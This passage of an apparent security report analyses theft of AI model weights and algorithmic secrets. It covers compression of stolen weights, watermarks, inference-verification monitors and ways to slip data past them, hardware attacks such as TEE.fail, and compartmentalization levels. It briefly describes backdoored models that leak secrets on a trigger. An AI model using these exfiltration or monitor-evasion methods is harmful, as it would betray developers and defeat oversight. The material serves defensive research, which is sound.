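| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 | 1 billion tokens |
| | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4 | 1 billion tokens |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 | None |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 | 50 million tokens |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 | 50 million tokens |
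| | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5 | 50 million tokens |

The strongest result is that the smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits. It scored 23.5, no better than guessing, when compressed to the same size with AQLM, a leading method for compressing models for normal use. A network with random weights scored 25.6 after the same recovery training, so the recovered model's knowledge came from the compressed file and not from the training.

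Brown and colleagues describe this result as 16-fold compression, but 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. The difference hardly affects the worked example, where the theft would take 1.7 days and succeed 92 percent of the time. Their claim that the compression did not reduce performance is a bigger problem, because the model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69. The original model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens, and the recovered one as if it were choosing among 40. That kind of damage can go undetected on a multiple-choice exam, but it might matter a good deal in long tasks where small mistakes accumulate.

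The larger model did worse, losing 5 points at 5-fold compression and 22 points at 10.5-fold. But it got a twentieth as much recovery training, so the comparison does not show whether larger models are harder to compress.

Repairing the smaller model took 1 billion tokens, only about 0.014 percent of the 7 trillion used in its original training. If the same fraction were enough for a model that cost $200 million to train, repair would cost around $30,000. Nobody has shown that that fraction would be enough for a model hundreds of times larger.

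The paper's headline range extends to 100-fold compression and its discussion to 160-fold, but both figures are extrapolations. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to 0.1 bits per parameter and found that the reconstructed weights were still close to the originals. They did not run the compressed model on any benchmark, so the test does not show that it would still work. They also found that error fell as model size increased within one family of smaller models, which is some reason to expect frontier models to compress well. The 32-fold compression in their theft calculations is also slightly beyond what they tested on MMLU, where the heaviest compression lowered the model's score by 8 points.

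For planning, it is reasonable to estimate that an attacker could compress a model stored at 16 bits per parameter 14-fold. Many companies already store models at 8 or 4 bits, so defenders who start from the file's actual size on disk should assume less compression. Shrinking a 4-bit file to 1.15 bits per parameter, for example, makes it only 3.5 times smaller.

### Marking and disguising the weights

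Brown and colleagues then tested three ways of altering the weights to make them harder to steal. In one, they trained a model to keep its performance while making its weights less correlated with each other, because compression exploits patterns. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent less effective, which would lengthen the theft in the worked example from 1.4 days to at most 1.6 days.

Another defense continually changes the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces stolen on different days should not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can undo much of this protection by converting the pieces to a common form. They recovered a single layer with very little training. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so the defense may make theft somewhat more difficult, but they concluded that it is not sufficient alone.

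The researchers were most optimistic about forensic watermarks. The defender makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode a short message, such as the time and the data center that copy came from. If the model later turns up elsewhere, the defender can read the message to learn where and when the theft happened. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 processor, and the researchers could still read the full message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

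That is a weak test of durability. The recovery training in the paper's theft experiment used 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many, and came after compression had changed nearly every weight. The paper reports no test of the watermark against that compression, and it did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. The defender also needs the stolen weights to read the watermark. A defender could get them if a thief posts them online, but probably not if an intelligence service runs the model in its own data center. Watermarks take few enough resources to be worth using anyway, mainly to help a company find out which of its systems leaked.

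### Checking the model's answers

A more direct way to stop hidden data is to check whether the model produced each reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on how language models choose words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The random numbers come from a formula whose starting value is called the seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same reply.

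The company logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, isolated server repeats the calculation for a random sample and looks for tokens that differ. An attacker who hides data by changing the model's word choices will cause mismatches. Checking a reply takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished reply in a single pass. The sample can be small. A company that sends 1 terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, sends about 500 million messages. If 1 percent carry stolen data, checking 0.02 percent of all messages would turn up about 1,000 messages with stolen data a day.

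But honest servers also cause mismatches, because computers round numbers as they calculate and a busy server may add them in a different order from the verifier. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the server outputs. The verifier has to accept such differences, and an attacker can hide data in them. The attacker can send one bit by choosing between two acceptable tokens, but nothing at a position where only one is acceptable.

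Rinberg and colleagues used this to calculate the most data any attacker could send through tokens the verifier would accept. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5 percent of what an attacker could send without verification. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the file 14-fold first would shorten the theft to about two weeks, even with verification.

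The method assumes that the verification server and the logs are secure, that the attacker cannot predict which replies the company will check, and that there is no other way to send data, such as varying the timing of messages. An attacker who breaks into the main servers might also break into the verifier. Rinberg and colleagues reply that the verifier does not have to be fast or serve customers directly, so a company can isolate it far more strictly.

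Verification may also make theft too expensive to be worthwhile. A reader of *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, an online post about this work, calculated that buying enough output to carry 1 terabyte would cost $1.4 million at $25 per million tokens. That calculation confuses bytes with bits, and the correct cost is about $11 million. A 200-fold restriction would raise it to about $2.3 billion, but 14-fold compression would reduce that to roughly $160 million. An attacker who hid data in other customers' replies would avoid this cost but would need a way to collect those replies.

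Limiting how much data leaks is easier than detecting a leak. Rinberg and colleagues classified individual tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous, and let each company decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an alarm. They report a false-flag rate of 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. Even at the lower rate, a company that checked all of its roughly 250 billion tokens a day would get about 25 million false flags daily.

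Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four models, the rule missed every run of an attack by someone who did not know the seed and raised an alarm on every matching run of honest traffic. The attack used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the classifier labeled suspicious but not dangerous. Ordinary rounding errors, meanwhile, occasionally produced tokens that looked dangerous. This result is consistent with the earlier limit on how much data can leak, which already allows for some leakage through suspicious tokens. But a company could have used the 2025 classifier in a reasonable way and learned nothing about an attack.

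Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many replies in a score that starts at 1. A reply can raise the score if it has a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily, and can lower it otherwise. The researchers set the size of these changes so that the expected score for honest traffic never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the score ever reaching 200 to at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. After allowing for errors in measuring honest traffic, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. These limits hold only while the prompts and the serving system stay similar to those used for that measurement.

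The new monitor caught every run of the attack that the old rule had missed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. It did less well against an attacker who knew the seed and so could limit changes to tokens that rounding might plausibly have altered. It caught every such attack on one 32-billion-parameter model at 0.026 bits per token, but none within 250 replies on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token.

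At that rate, 250 billion tokens a day would carry slightly less than 1 gigabyte of stolen data. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would take almost three years, or about 75 days if the thief could compress it 14-fold. These estimates are probably too favorable to the thief. A service of that size sends 250 replies in a fraction of a second, so a real theft would give the monitor billions of replies to examine. The researchers also set the monitor's thresholds using only 125 honest replies per model, and more data would let them set tighter ones. However, the monitor will not detect an attack that stays within the normal rate of mismatches, no matter how many replies it examines.

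None of these methods protects small files. The 2-megabyte training pipeline from the earlier example would need about three minutes of the same traffic.

### How confidential computing works

Egress limits and output checks assume that an attacker has already reached the weights. Confidential computing, the hardware encryption that RAND recommends at SL4, tries to keep the attacker from reading them at all. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the main parts fit together on current hardware. For model weights, the process would go roughly as follows:

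1. The developer encrypts the weights before they reach the data center and keeps the key on a separate server. A stolen copy of the stored file is useless without the key.
2. When a machine starts, its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which changes if anyone alters that software. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The graphics processor (GPU) provides a similar signed report. This step is called attestation.
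3. The key server checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it releases the key.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside a protected environment. The main processor encrypts that environment's memory, and data also travels in encrypted form between the processor and the GPU and from one GPU to another.

A cloud provider's administrator, or a hacker who controls the machine's main operating system, should therefore see only encrypted data. But the approved software has to use the weights, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that software can reach them. Confidential computing would not stop the attacker in Brown and colleagues' model if the break-in happened inside the protected environment, so it cannot replace an egress limit.

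The weights also sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the chip controls who may read this memory but does not encrypt it, because the GPU reads the weights constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow. According to the paper, confidential computing already adds a delay of 10 to 20 percent, and most companies run their models without it.

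Nvidia does not promise protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, the company's threat model excludes attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* finds the same exclusion across commercial chips and adds that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depends partly on the main processor. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore weaken the GPU's protection.

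### Laboratory attacks on confidential computing

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated this in October 2025 with an attack called TEE.fail. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the protected environment described above.) They placed a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard and observed the encrypted data passing through. Intel's and AMD's chips always encrypt the same data at the same location in the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secret keys.

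Among them were attestation keys, which the chip uses to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), the researchers said they obtained some of these keys from fully updated machines. They could then run AI workloads without any protection while passing Nvidia's checks. This breaks the third step of the process, because the key server could send the key to a machine that only appears secure.

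SecurityWeek reported that the device used in the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary parts, whereas earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the core of the machine's operating system, and that the attack takes about three minutes. TEE.fail works with DDR5, the type of memory used in the newest servers. Two earlier attacks that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, also used a device on the memory connection, but they worked only with the older DDR4.

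Intel and AMD published advisories, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix. That is consistent with threat models that exclude physical attacks, and it leaves protection against them to the data center's physical security.

Even RAND's weakest attacker class, with a budget of $1,000, could afford the device, so its price will not deter anyone. The need for physical access to the server keeps most attackers out, including remote hackers, but it does not stop a bribed technician or an intelligence agency that intercepts equipment during delivery. Against such opponents, the hardware's protection depends on the locks, guards and supply chain around it. A developer could also set its key server to accept only specific machines that it has inspected and keeps under guard, so that a key extracted from another genuine chip would not be enough.

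### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, a system built by Jain and colleagues, is meant to protect weights that are unencrypted in GPU memory. AI software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a regular order. Someone who copies the raw memory, or records the traffic between the processor and the GPU, can use this regularity to tell which numbers belong to which part of the model. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Hermes, in which researchers perfectly reconstructed a neural network from recorded traffic alone.

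CloakLM scatters the weights across physical memory, shuffles their order and limits how much useful data can pass over the link to the processor. The software running the model keeps a map of where everything is, but an outsider without the map gets only fragments. Jain and colleagues report speeds close to normal on Llama and Qwen models and strong resistance to both kinds of copying. CloakLM needs no special hardware, so a company could use it on rented machines that do not support confidential computing, or alongside confidential computing on those that do.

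The CloakLM paper describes its aim as making theft harder, not guaranteeing secrecy. The numbers remain readable, and a thief might find statistical clues to their original order, much as Brown and colleagues did with weights that had changed from day to day. CloakLM is meant for attackers outside the serving software, such as another customer of the same cloud provider or a technician with a probe. An attacker who takes over the machine's operating system can read the map and reassemble the model.

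## Why algorithmic secrets leak through people

Data center defenses depend on the weights being a large file that a company can keep in a few known places. A company cannot confine ideas in the same way, because researchers have to discuss them, write them down and remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that completely isolating algorithmic secrets is extremely difficult and may be impossible. The experts they consulted ranked human intelligence, or obtaining information through people, as the top threat.

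That ranking comes from a small group of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten contributed remotely, and the researchers held eight 45-minute interviews. Eight of the experts worked in security engineering or security leadership, three in hardware security and three in human intelligence. Only one was an AI researcher, though people who build models are best placed to judge how much of a training method a stranger can pick up from a short conversation. The 2024 study of weights, by comparison, consulted 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies.

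The ratings are judgments too. The experts answered yes or no to whether each class of attacker could feasibly carry out each attack, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. (Another passage of the study describes the experts scoring from 1 to 5 directly.) A combined score mostly reflects how many experts thought an attack was possible, not how likely it was to succeed. Readers cannot check the scores, because the appendix that should list them covers another subject. The study's reasoning about why secrets leak is therefore more useful than its rankings.

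### What decides how a secret leaks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how exposed a secret is. The most obvious is size. An employee can memorize a short trick, but a thief has to copy a long pipeline from a machine, which gives the company a chance to detect the copying.

The number of people who need the secret may matter as much. A small team can keep a way of cleaning data to itself, but a method for running models cheaply has to reach the engineers who operate the servers. A company can reduce the number of people who need direct access to weights by building a hardened interface that lets researchers use a model without being able to copy it. It can rarely do the same for methods, because a researcher who applies a new optimizer generally knows what it does, and so does the colleague who reviews her code.

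How a thief can steal a secret depends on where the company keeps it. The thief can break into a server for code, steal a laptop for documents, photograph a whiteboard, or get an inventor to talk over dinner. Most secrets exist in several of these forms, so the researchers did not try to match particular controls to particular kinds of secret.

Outsiders can also infer some secrets from the product. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before answering, rivals know that the approach works and can start looking for the details. Benchmark scores and response times may give clues to a model's architecture. But a subtle change to the training process may leave no outward sign, so good security might keep it secret for years.

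None of these properties depends on what the secret is worth. A change that saves 10 percent of a $200 million training run is worth $20 million per run, whether it takes one sentence or 50,000 lines to describe. Valuable secrets may even be harder to keep, because a company will want to use its best methods in every project and so will teach them to more people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report no strong link between value and ease of defense, but they argue from examples such as the transformer and did not measure a sample of secrets. Still, one good example is enough to show that a company that guards only its largest assets can lose its most valuable idea.

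### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

The study lists 44 methods of theft in the same nine categories that the weights report used. Six of them are new.

| Category | Methods for weights (2024) | Methods for secrets (2026) | New methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 3 | |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 | |
| Bypassing the main defenses | 3 | 2 | |
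| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Surveillance from outside a building; surveillance from inside it |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Elicitation in conversation; former employees |
| Total | 38 | 44 | 6 |

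Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the other 38 as inherited from the weights report, but the counts by category show that they also merged some old entries and split others. The first four rows, mostly ordinary hacking, shrank from 15 methods to 10. The number of methods under unusual access, which includes most kinds of eavesdropping, tripled. The totals depend on how finely the researchers divided each category, so they do not measure risk.

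Eavesdropping has become more important because it can capture algorithmic secrets. A spy who films a screen cannot record a terabyte of weights and can at best hope for a password that helps with the next step, but if the screen shows a training method, the film may be all the spy needs. One handheld directional microphone on sale has an effective range of 150 meters, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 2014 that they could recover speech from high-speed video of a chip bag vibrating in the room. A spy with brief access to the building can also leave a device behind. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a microphone inside, and the Americans did not find the microphone until 1952.

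Reading over someone's shoulder requires no equipment. The study cites a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, a research company, in which hired hackers walked through the offices of 46 companies in eight countries looking for sensitive information in plain view. They found some in 91 percent of attempts, and in about half the attempts they did so in less than 15 minutes. The rate for AI secrets is probably lower, because a hacker would have to find a particular research method and understand it. But researchers also work on trains, in cafés and at conferences, where an observer doesn't have to get into an office.

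Data poisoning is the most speculative addition. An attacker would plant examples in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then copies secrets to a less secure place. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The experiment showed that such a trigger can work, but it did not involve stealing secrets.

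AI tools can also leak secrets without an attacker. If a coding assistant has access to all of a company's code, everyone who uses it effectively has that access too, so it may suggest part of a secret method to an engineer who has no permission to see it.

### Why the experts put people first

Elicitation is conversation designed to draw out information without the other person noticing. It can take place at a conference, in a technical forum or over drinks, and the person asking may appear to want only advice or company. AI researchers are good targets even when they are careful. Their field rewards open discussion, and people who work with both protected methods and ordinary professional knowledge every day often find it hard to tell them apart.

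The same difficulty continues after employees leave, because they still know what they learned even after returning their laptops and losing their logins. Some may pass it on for money or to advance their careers. Others may use a former employer's method in a new job without realizing it is secret. This makes a nondisclosure agreement a weak safeguard, since people may not know that it covers the information they are using.

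Bribery, blackmail, seduction and placing a trained agent among a company's job applicants threaten weights as well. But someone who agrees to steal weights still has to copy a guarded file of several terabytes, which the company may notice, while revealing a method may only require talking. This difference seems a stronger argument for the experts' ranking than their agreement on it.

The argument applies best to small secrets. An attacker who wants a long training pipeline is probably still better off breaking into a researcher's computer. The experts judged five kinds of attack feasible even for an amateur (OC1), and only two of them, exploiting former employees and tricking current ones, work through people. The other three are using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tampering with outside software.

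The ranking by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also groups deliberate spying with innocent carelessness, such as saying too much in a conference talk, under human intelligence. A security team would want to separate the two, because carelessness may cause most leaks while spying causes the most serious ones. Training can reduce careless talk, but it does little about an employee who has taken a bribe.

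### One secret, from whiteboard to rival

The study illustrates its advice with an imaginary company, FrontierOrg, whose training team has found a way to train models to a given level of capability with much less computing power than competitors need. Suppose the key part of the method is the order in which the model sees different kinds of data, and that it leaks in the following way.

Three researchers work out an algorithmic idea at a whiteboard in a glass-walled meeting room. One of them photographs the board, and her phone copies the picture to a personal cloud account. She writes up the idea in a shared document, and a colleague pastes a summary into a chat channel that 60 people can read. Within a week, the secret exists in at least five places besides the researchers' memories: the phone, the cloud account, the document, the chat channel and the code that tests it.

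Two months later, at dinner during a conference, an engineer from a start-up complains to her that his training runs become unstable whenever he adds computer code late in the process. She replies that her team had the same trouble until they moved the code to the beginning. She thinks of this as a kindness to a colleague. The engineer also advises a rival laboratory, which tries the change on a small model and confirms within two weeks that it works.

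Her reply was shorter than 100 characters. If FrontierOrg had installed every major protection for weights, all of them could have worked perfectly that evening:

| Protection for weights | Why it missed the leak |
|---|---|
| Egress limit | The sentence never crossed the company's network |
| Encryption and confidential computing | The rival did not need to read the weights |
| Two-party approval | Nobody needs approval to speak at dinner |
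| Hardened interface | It kept the researcher from copying the model, but the experiments she ran through it taught her the secret |
| Checks on the model's answers | They cover replies to customers |
| Monitoring of employees' file access | She had opened only the files for her own project |

The rival got only part of the recipe, and its engineers will have to find the best proportions and timing themselves. But they know where to look, which may save them most of the failed experiments that FrontierOrg paid for.

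### From need-to-know to sealed buildings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and assumes that the weights are suitably protected too. The two levels can differ, so a company that thinks its weights are the more likely target might reasonably choose SL4 for weights and ISL2 for secrets.

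The main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person can reach only the part that the work requires. A simple calculation shows what it can achieve. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and ten secrets, and each researcher independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking everything he or she knows. If everyone knows everything, the chance of losing any given secret within a year is 63 percent, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people with access to the weights, and a single leak loses all ten. If 100 people know each secret and nobody knows two, the chance of losing any given secret is

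1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent.

The chance that at least one secret leaks is still 63 percent, but the expected loss falls from 6.3 secrets a year to just under one.

At ISL1, which is meant to stop amateurs, the company does not limit which employees can see its research. It keeps experimental models off the public internet, watches laptops and networks for intruders, and has staff sign nondisclosure agreements that explicitly cover methods. The study follows one request through every level. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at FrontierOrg, wants to know how the recipe's savings depend on the data. At ISL1, she opens the training team's files and reads the entire recipe. Anyone who stole her password, or any other employee's, could do the same.

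At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with people who need it. Dr. Chen has to ask, and the head of the training team sends her a summary of how the savings vary, without the recipe. The company also encrypts laptops, forbids staff to send secrets by text message or personal email, and trains them to expect spies. It keeps its most sensitive methods out of the training data for models the public can use, unless a review finds the risk acceptable. When people leave, it collects their devices and reminds them of their obligations. The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, and most of the measures cost little. However, no software enforces the limits on sharing research, so they still depend on managers' judgment.

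ISL3 makes the division formal. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own nondisclosure agreement, and the login system enforces the boundaries. The training team's codeword is ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. When an ALPINE researcher prepares a sanitized summary for Dr. Chen, monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. The company bans personal devices and memory sticks from research work, restricts screenshots, requires clear desks, covers windows and screens new employees. These rules would have prevented several of the leaks that came before the dinner, including the photograph on a personal phone and the summary in a chat channel.

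They would probably not have prevented the dinner conversation. ISL3 is supposed to stop malicious insiders, but a member of ALPINE can describe the recipe from memory without opening a file or triggering an alert. ISL3 limits how much each insider knows and makes it hard to collect secrets from other teams, but "can likely thwart" overstates its protection against a traitor on the team that holds the secret.

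At ISL4 the opponent is a foreign intelligence agency. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files. The operating system marks any document that draws on a secret and blocks its export. Two ALPINE staff must approve Dr. Chen's summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it as hers if it leaked. The company may also give different people slightly different versions of a recipe, each with its own false details, a technique known as a canary trap. If a version turns up elsewhere, those details show who leaked it. Marks and false details help trace a stolen document, but they would not have identified the researcher at dinner, because she passed on only the central idea.

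ISL4 also regulates parts of employees' private lives. Staff must report relationships that might expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel, and take vacations so that a substitute can notice anything odd in their work. They may work remotely only from a few approved offices, and guards search them when they leave secure areas. Inside those areas, the company removes Wi-Fi, bans personal phones and cloud-based coding assistants, and builds soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these physical measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. Both groups may be right, since they know different kinds of attackers.

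At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through an administrator, who may know that she is asking but may not see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point, since no network connects the compartments. Each group works in its own sealed building, built to the US government's standard for a SCIF, a facility for handling the most sensitive intelligence. Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments. Staff hold a government clearance or the equivalent, do no secret work at home, and may not discuss it outside approved rooms, even in private. The company restricts their travel and might require them to live on site or next door. The buildings and clearances alone could take years and might need government help, and there is serious dispute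 over how much these measures would hinder research.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an attacker facing ISL5 must mount a separate operation against every compartment. That is a strong defense for a company whose lead consists of hundreds of small improvements. It is weaker if much of the lead comes from one or two compact ideas, because the attacker then needs only one recruit in the right compartment. Strict vetting and the ban on outside conversation should still make that recruit harder to find.

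All five levels also do little to stop employees from taking secrets to a rival when they change jobs. None of the measures that the study adds for secrets prevents such a move. The company can take back equipment and warn people about their agreements, but they still leave with what they know.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The researcher was able to leak a secret over dinner because she could put it into words. Some skills depend on tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody could. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not teach it by letter. If much of a frontier developer's advantage is tacit, eavesdropping and elicitation are less dangerous than the experts feared.

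The history of nuclear weapons provides a test. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a bomb depends so much on tacit knowledge that a country starting from documents would have to reinvent part of what it hoped to copy. The two sociologists' chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who said that newcomers learn by working beside experienced designers. A newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to write a classified textbook that would make all this knowledge explicit, but gave up.

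The laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. Designers still had to judge which parts of a prediction to trust, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosive energy was within 25 percent of it. By one estimate, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

The Soviet bomb project is the closest thing to an experiment in stealing a method. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb design the United States later used at Nagasaki. Soviet scientists set out to copy it. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the work still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. The project's leader, Yuli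 Khariton, said his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

The delay was only partly due to a lack of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, which no description could have supplied. According to MacKenzie, Fuchs's documents did give the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. An AI company can gain the same benefit by learning which of a rival's experiments failed. "We tried that and it didn't work" takes seconds to say, requires no skill to understand, and can save months of work.

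The rest of the record is mixed. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the documents from Los Alamos, and its first two tests in 1953 failed badly. But it had deliberately chosen a new design, so the failures are weak evidence about copying. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and still needed longer than the original project had taken, which suggests that a few experienced people cannot replace a whole organization. However, every country that followed the United States appears to have succeeded with its first test. Some of the designers also had a motive to stress their personal judgment, since they were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing. Even Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

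Tacit knowledge probably makes up a smaller share of the know-how in AI than in weapons design. A stolen program is identical to the original, whereas two castings of high explosive always differ slightly. A rival can also try a new training method on a small model within days, while weapons designers could run only a few, very expensive tests. A good description of a compact method like Muon is probably almost enough to reproduce it.

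The largest training runs are like bomb tests in that a company can afford only a few, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Engineers who have rescued several failing runs can probably judge what to change in ways they could not fully explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognize tacit knowledge as one form a secret can take but do not estimate how much of a developer's lead consists of it.

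A rival can gain that judgment by hiring an engineer who has it, but not by planting a microphone, stealing a laptop or asking a clever question at dinner. A company still has its file after a thief copies it, but when an experienced engineer leaves for a rival, the company may lose the skill that the rival gains. If training a replacement takes anything like the five to ten years that weapons designers needed, the skill may be obsolete by then.

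Compartmentalization makes this problem worse. Limiting how many people know a secret protects it if they can put it into words, but tacit knowledge survives when many people share it, because newcomers learn it by working with those who have it. MacKenzie found that younger designers in the weapons laboratories brought their results to senior colleagues for review, and no design went into production without criticism from many others. A rival who hired one designer from such a group would get only part of its judgment, and the group would keep most of it. A compartment of four people that lost one would not have enough people left to keep most of its judgment.

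The stricter security levels may also give people a reason to leave. A researcher who dislikes travel approvals, searches at the door and company housing can take their know-how to a competitor with looser rules.

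## What measurements show about the worth and lifespan of algorithmic secrets

Strict secrecy is hard on a company and its staff, so a developer needs to know how much a method is worth and how soon rivals would find it on their own. No one has measured either directly, but researchers have measured how fast methods improve across the field and how far followers trail the leaders.

### Measuring progress in methods

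Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the reduction in computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If training a model to a certain score took 3,000 chips for a month with last year's methods and takes 1,000 chips for a month with this year's, the methods have become three times as efficient.

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, the amount of training data and how well it predicted standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law:

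L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's prediction error, or loss, N is its number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by some factor, then looked for the factors that best fit the data.

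"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a preferred estimate that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the rounded figure of eight months, which is about a threefold efficiency gain a year. The interval corresponds to gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, a wide range for anyone trying to price a secret.

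The estimate covers only pre-training, and Ho and colleagues warn that it is unreliable for short periods or single inventions. It also cannot separate better methods from better data. It implies a 22,000-fold gain when extended over 2014 to 2023, but the researchers observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their dataset.

The later experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) help explain why. They showed that the gain depends heavily on the size of the training run. For very small models, all the innovations tested amounted to only about an eightfold improvement. At 2023 computing levels the gains were far larger, and 72 percent of them (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla scaling law, which corrected how developers divide computation between model size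 and data. Ho and colleagues gave the transformer a smaller role, a 7-fold gain equal to nearly two years of average progress, but their interval ran from 3-fold to 46-fold.

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022. These were the two largest gains in the record, so the threefold rate mostly describes published methods. Leading companies now publish much less, and their private progress could be faster or slower than that rate.

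*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar figure from more recent data. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of running models at a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because chips got cheaper and companies cut their profit margins. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which many firms compete to host, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about threefold a year.

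This agreement is partly luck, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, while Ho and colleagues measured the cost of training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that published estimates of the efficiency trend still differ by a factor of ten. Threefold a year is a reasonable middle value but not a fixed rate.

### A sudden change in 2026

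In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Frontier developers rarely release such data. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research nonprofit METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

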